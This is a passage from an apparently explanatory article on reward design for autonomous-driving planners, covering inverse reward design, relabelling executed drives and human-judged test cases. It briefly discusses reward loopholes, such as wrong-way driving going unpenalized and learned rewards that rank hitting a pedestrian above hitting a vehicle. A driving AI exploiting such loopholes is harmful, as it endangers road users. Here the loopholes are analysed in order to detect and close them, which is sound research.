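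The evidence for staying close to human driving is mixed. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes a reward based on distance from an expert's path, which makes sense only near that path, where other traffic would still behave roughly as recorded. Training therefore stops an episode when the car strays too far. Among the planners in the table, NoRD chooses from a fixed set of human-derived trajectories and kept its gains in both tests. But Qwen-Drive, whose reward included closeness to the recorded human path, had the largest reversal. *Beyond the Benchmark* added a bonus for keeping the first part of each plan within the human range of speed changes, which raised success from 94.4% to 95.2%, a gain of less than one event in 90.

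Inverse reward design treats the reward an engineer wrote as evidence about the true one. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed it in 2017. They assumed that an engineer tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the situations the engineer had in mind. If $\tilde w$ is the set of weights the engineer chose, the probability of the true weights $w$ is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(w)\,\frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot f(\tilde w)}}{Z(w)}$$

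Here $f(\tilde w)$ is the average features of the driving that the chosen reward produces in those situations, $\beta$ measures how good the engineer is at choosing, and $Z(w)$ sums the exponential over all rewards the engineer could have chosen. If wrong-way driving was never possible in the test scenes, its weight had no effect there, so a weight of zero is no evidence of whether such driving is harmful. In that case, a cautious planner would avoid wrong-way driving.

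This is a sensible way to interpret a reward that someone tuned by trial and error. But the feature still has to be on the list, and a planner that avoids everything unfamiliar may hardly move in a new city. The original experiments used small artificial worlds, so they provide little evidence of how the method would perform in traffic.

The strongest evidence here is for fresh labels on the policy's own driving. *Beyond the Benchmark* switched from scoring single plans to scoring the drive that resulted when the planner repeatedly carried out the start of a plan and replanned. The planner received its own updated speed and position, but the camera images still came from the recording. This change alone raised success from 78.1% to 94.4%. Generating new images to match the car's movements did no better, at 93.0%, and took 17 seconds per simulated drive instead of 0.9. On NAVSIM, where there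 had been no reversal, scoring executed drives and adding the human-range bonus raised success by only 1.3 points.

The labels in that experiment came from software. With people as judges, each round takes time and money, though Yang and colleagues note that labels are most useful in the situations the policy reaches. Relabelling also can't reveal an outcome that the judge ignores. If the team uses the same score to judge every new drive, wrong-way driving goes unpenalized no matter how many rounds they run.

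Teams can also close loopholes they already know about, as Lu and colleagues did when they changed Waymo's rater score for training, but this does not close the loopholes they have not found.

### The tests also depend on human judgment

Each of these tests requires someone to specify the right answer. If people knew the right answer in general, they could write the reward themselves instead of learning it.

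The objection is weaker for simple cases, because people can agree on a comparison without agreeing on a whole reward. They can agree that staying parked is better than driving when a crash is certain, without deciding how large the penalty for a crash should be. Such cases can catch real errors, as when two of Helou and colleagues' trained models ranked hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle.

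A rough estimate of the acceptable crash rate can be enough to judge a reward's indifference point. Knox and colleagues note that American society lets 16-year-olds drive and forbids drunk driving, which puts very loose limits on the crash rate it accepts. A reward whose indifference point is one collision every 105 km falls far outside those limits.

Simple cases can't settle how much delay a smoother ride is worth or how assertively a car should merge in a particular city. A learned reward is also most likely to get simple cases right, so passing them is weak evidence that it gets the others right. For the disputed cases, a company could publish the comparisons it used and the crash risk its reward allows, so that regulators and other road users could challenge the company's judgment.
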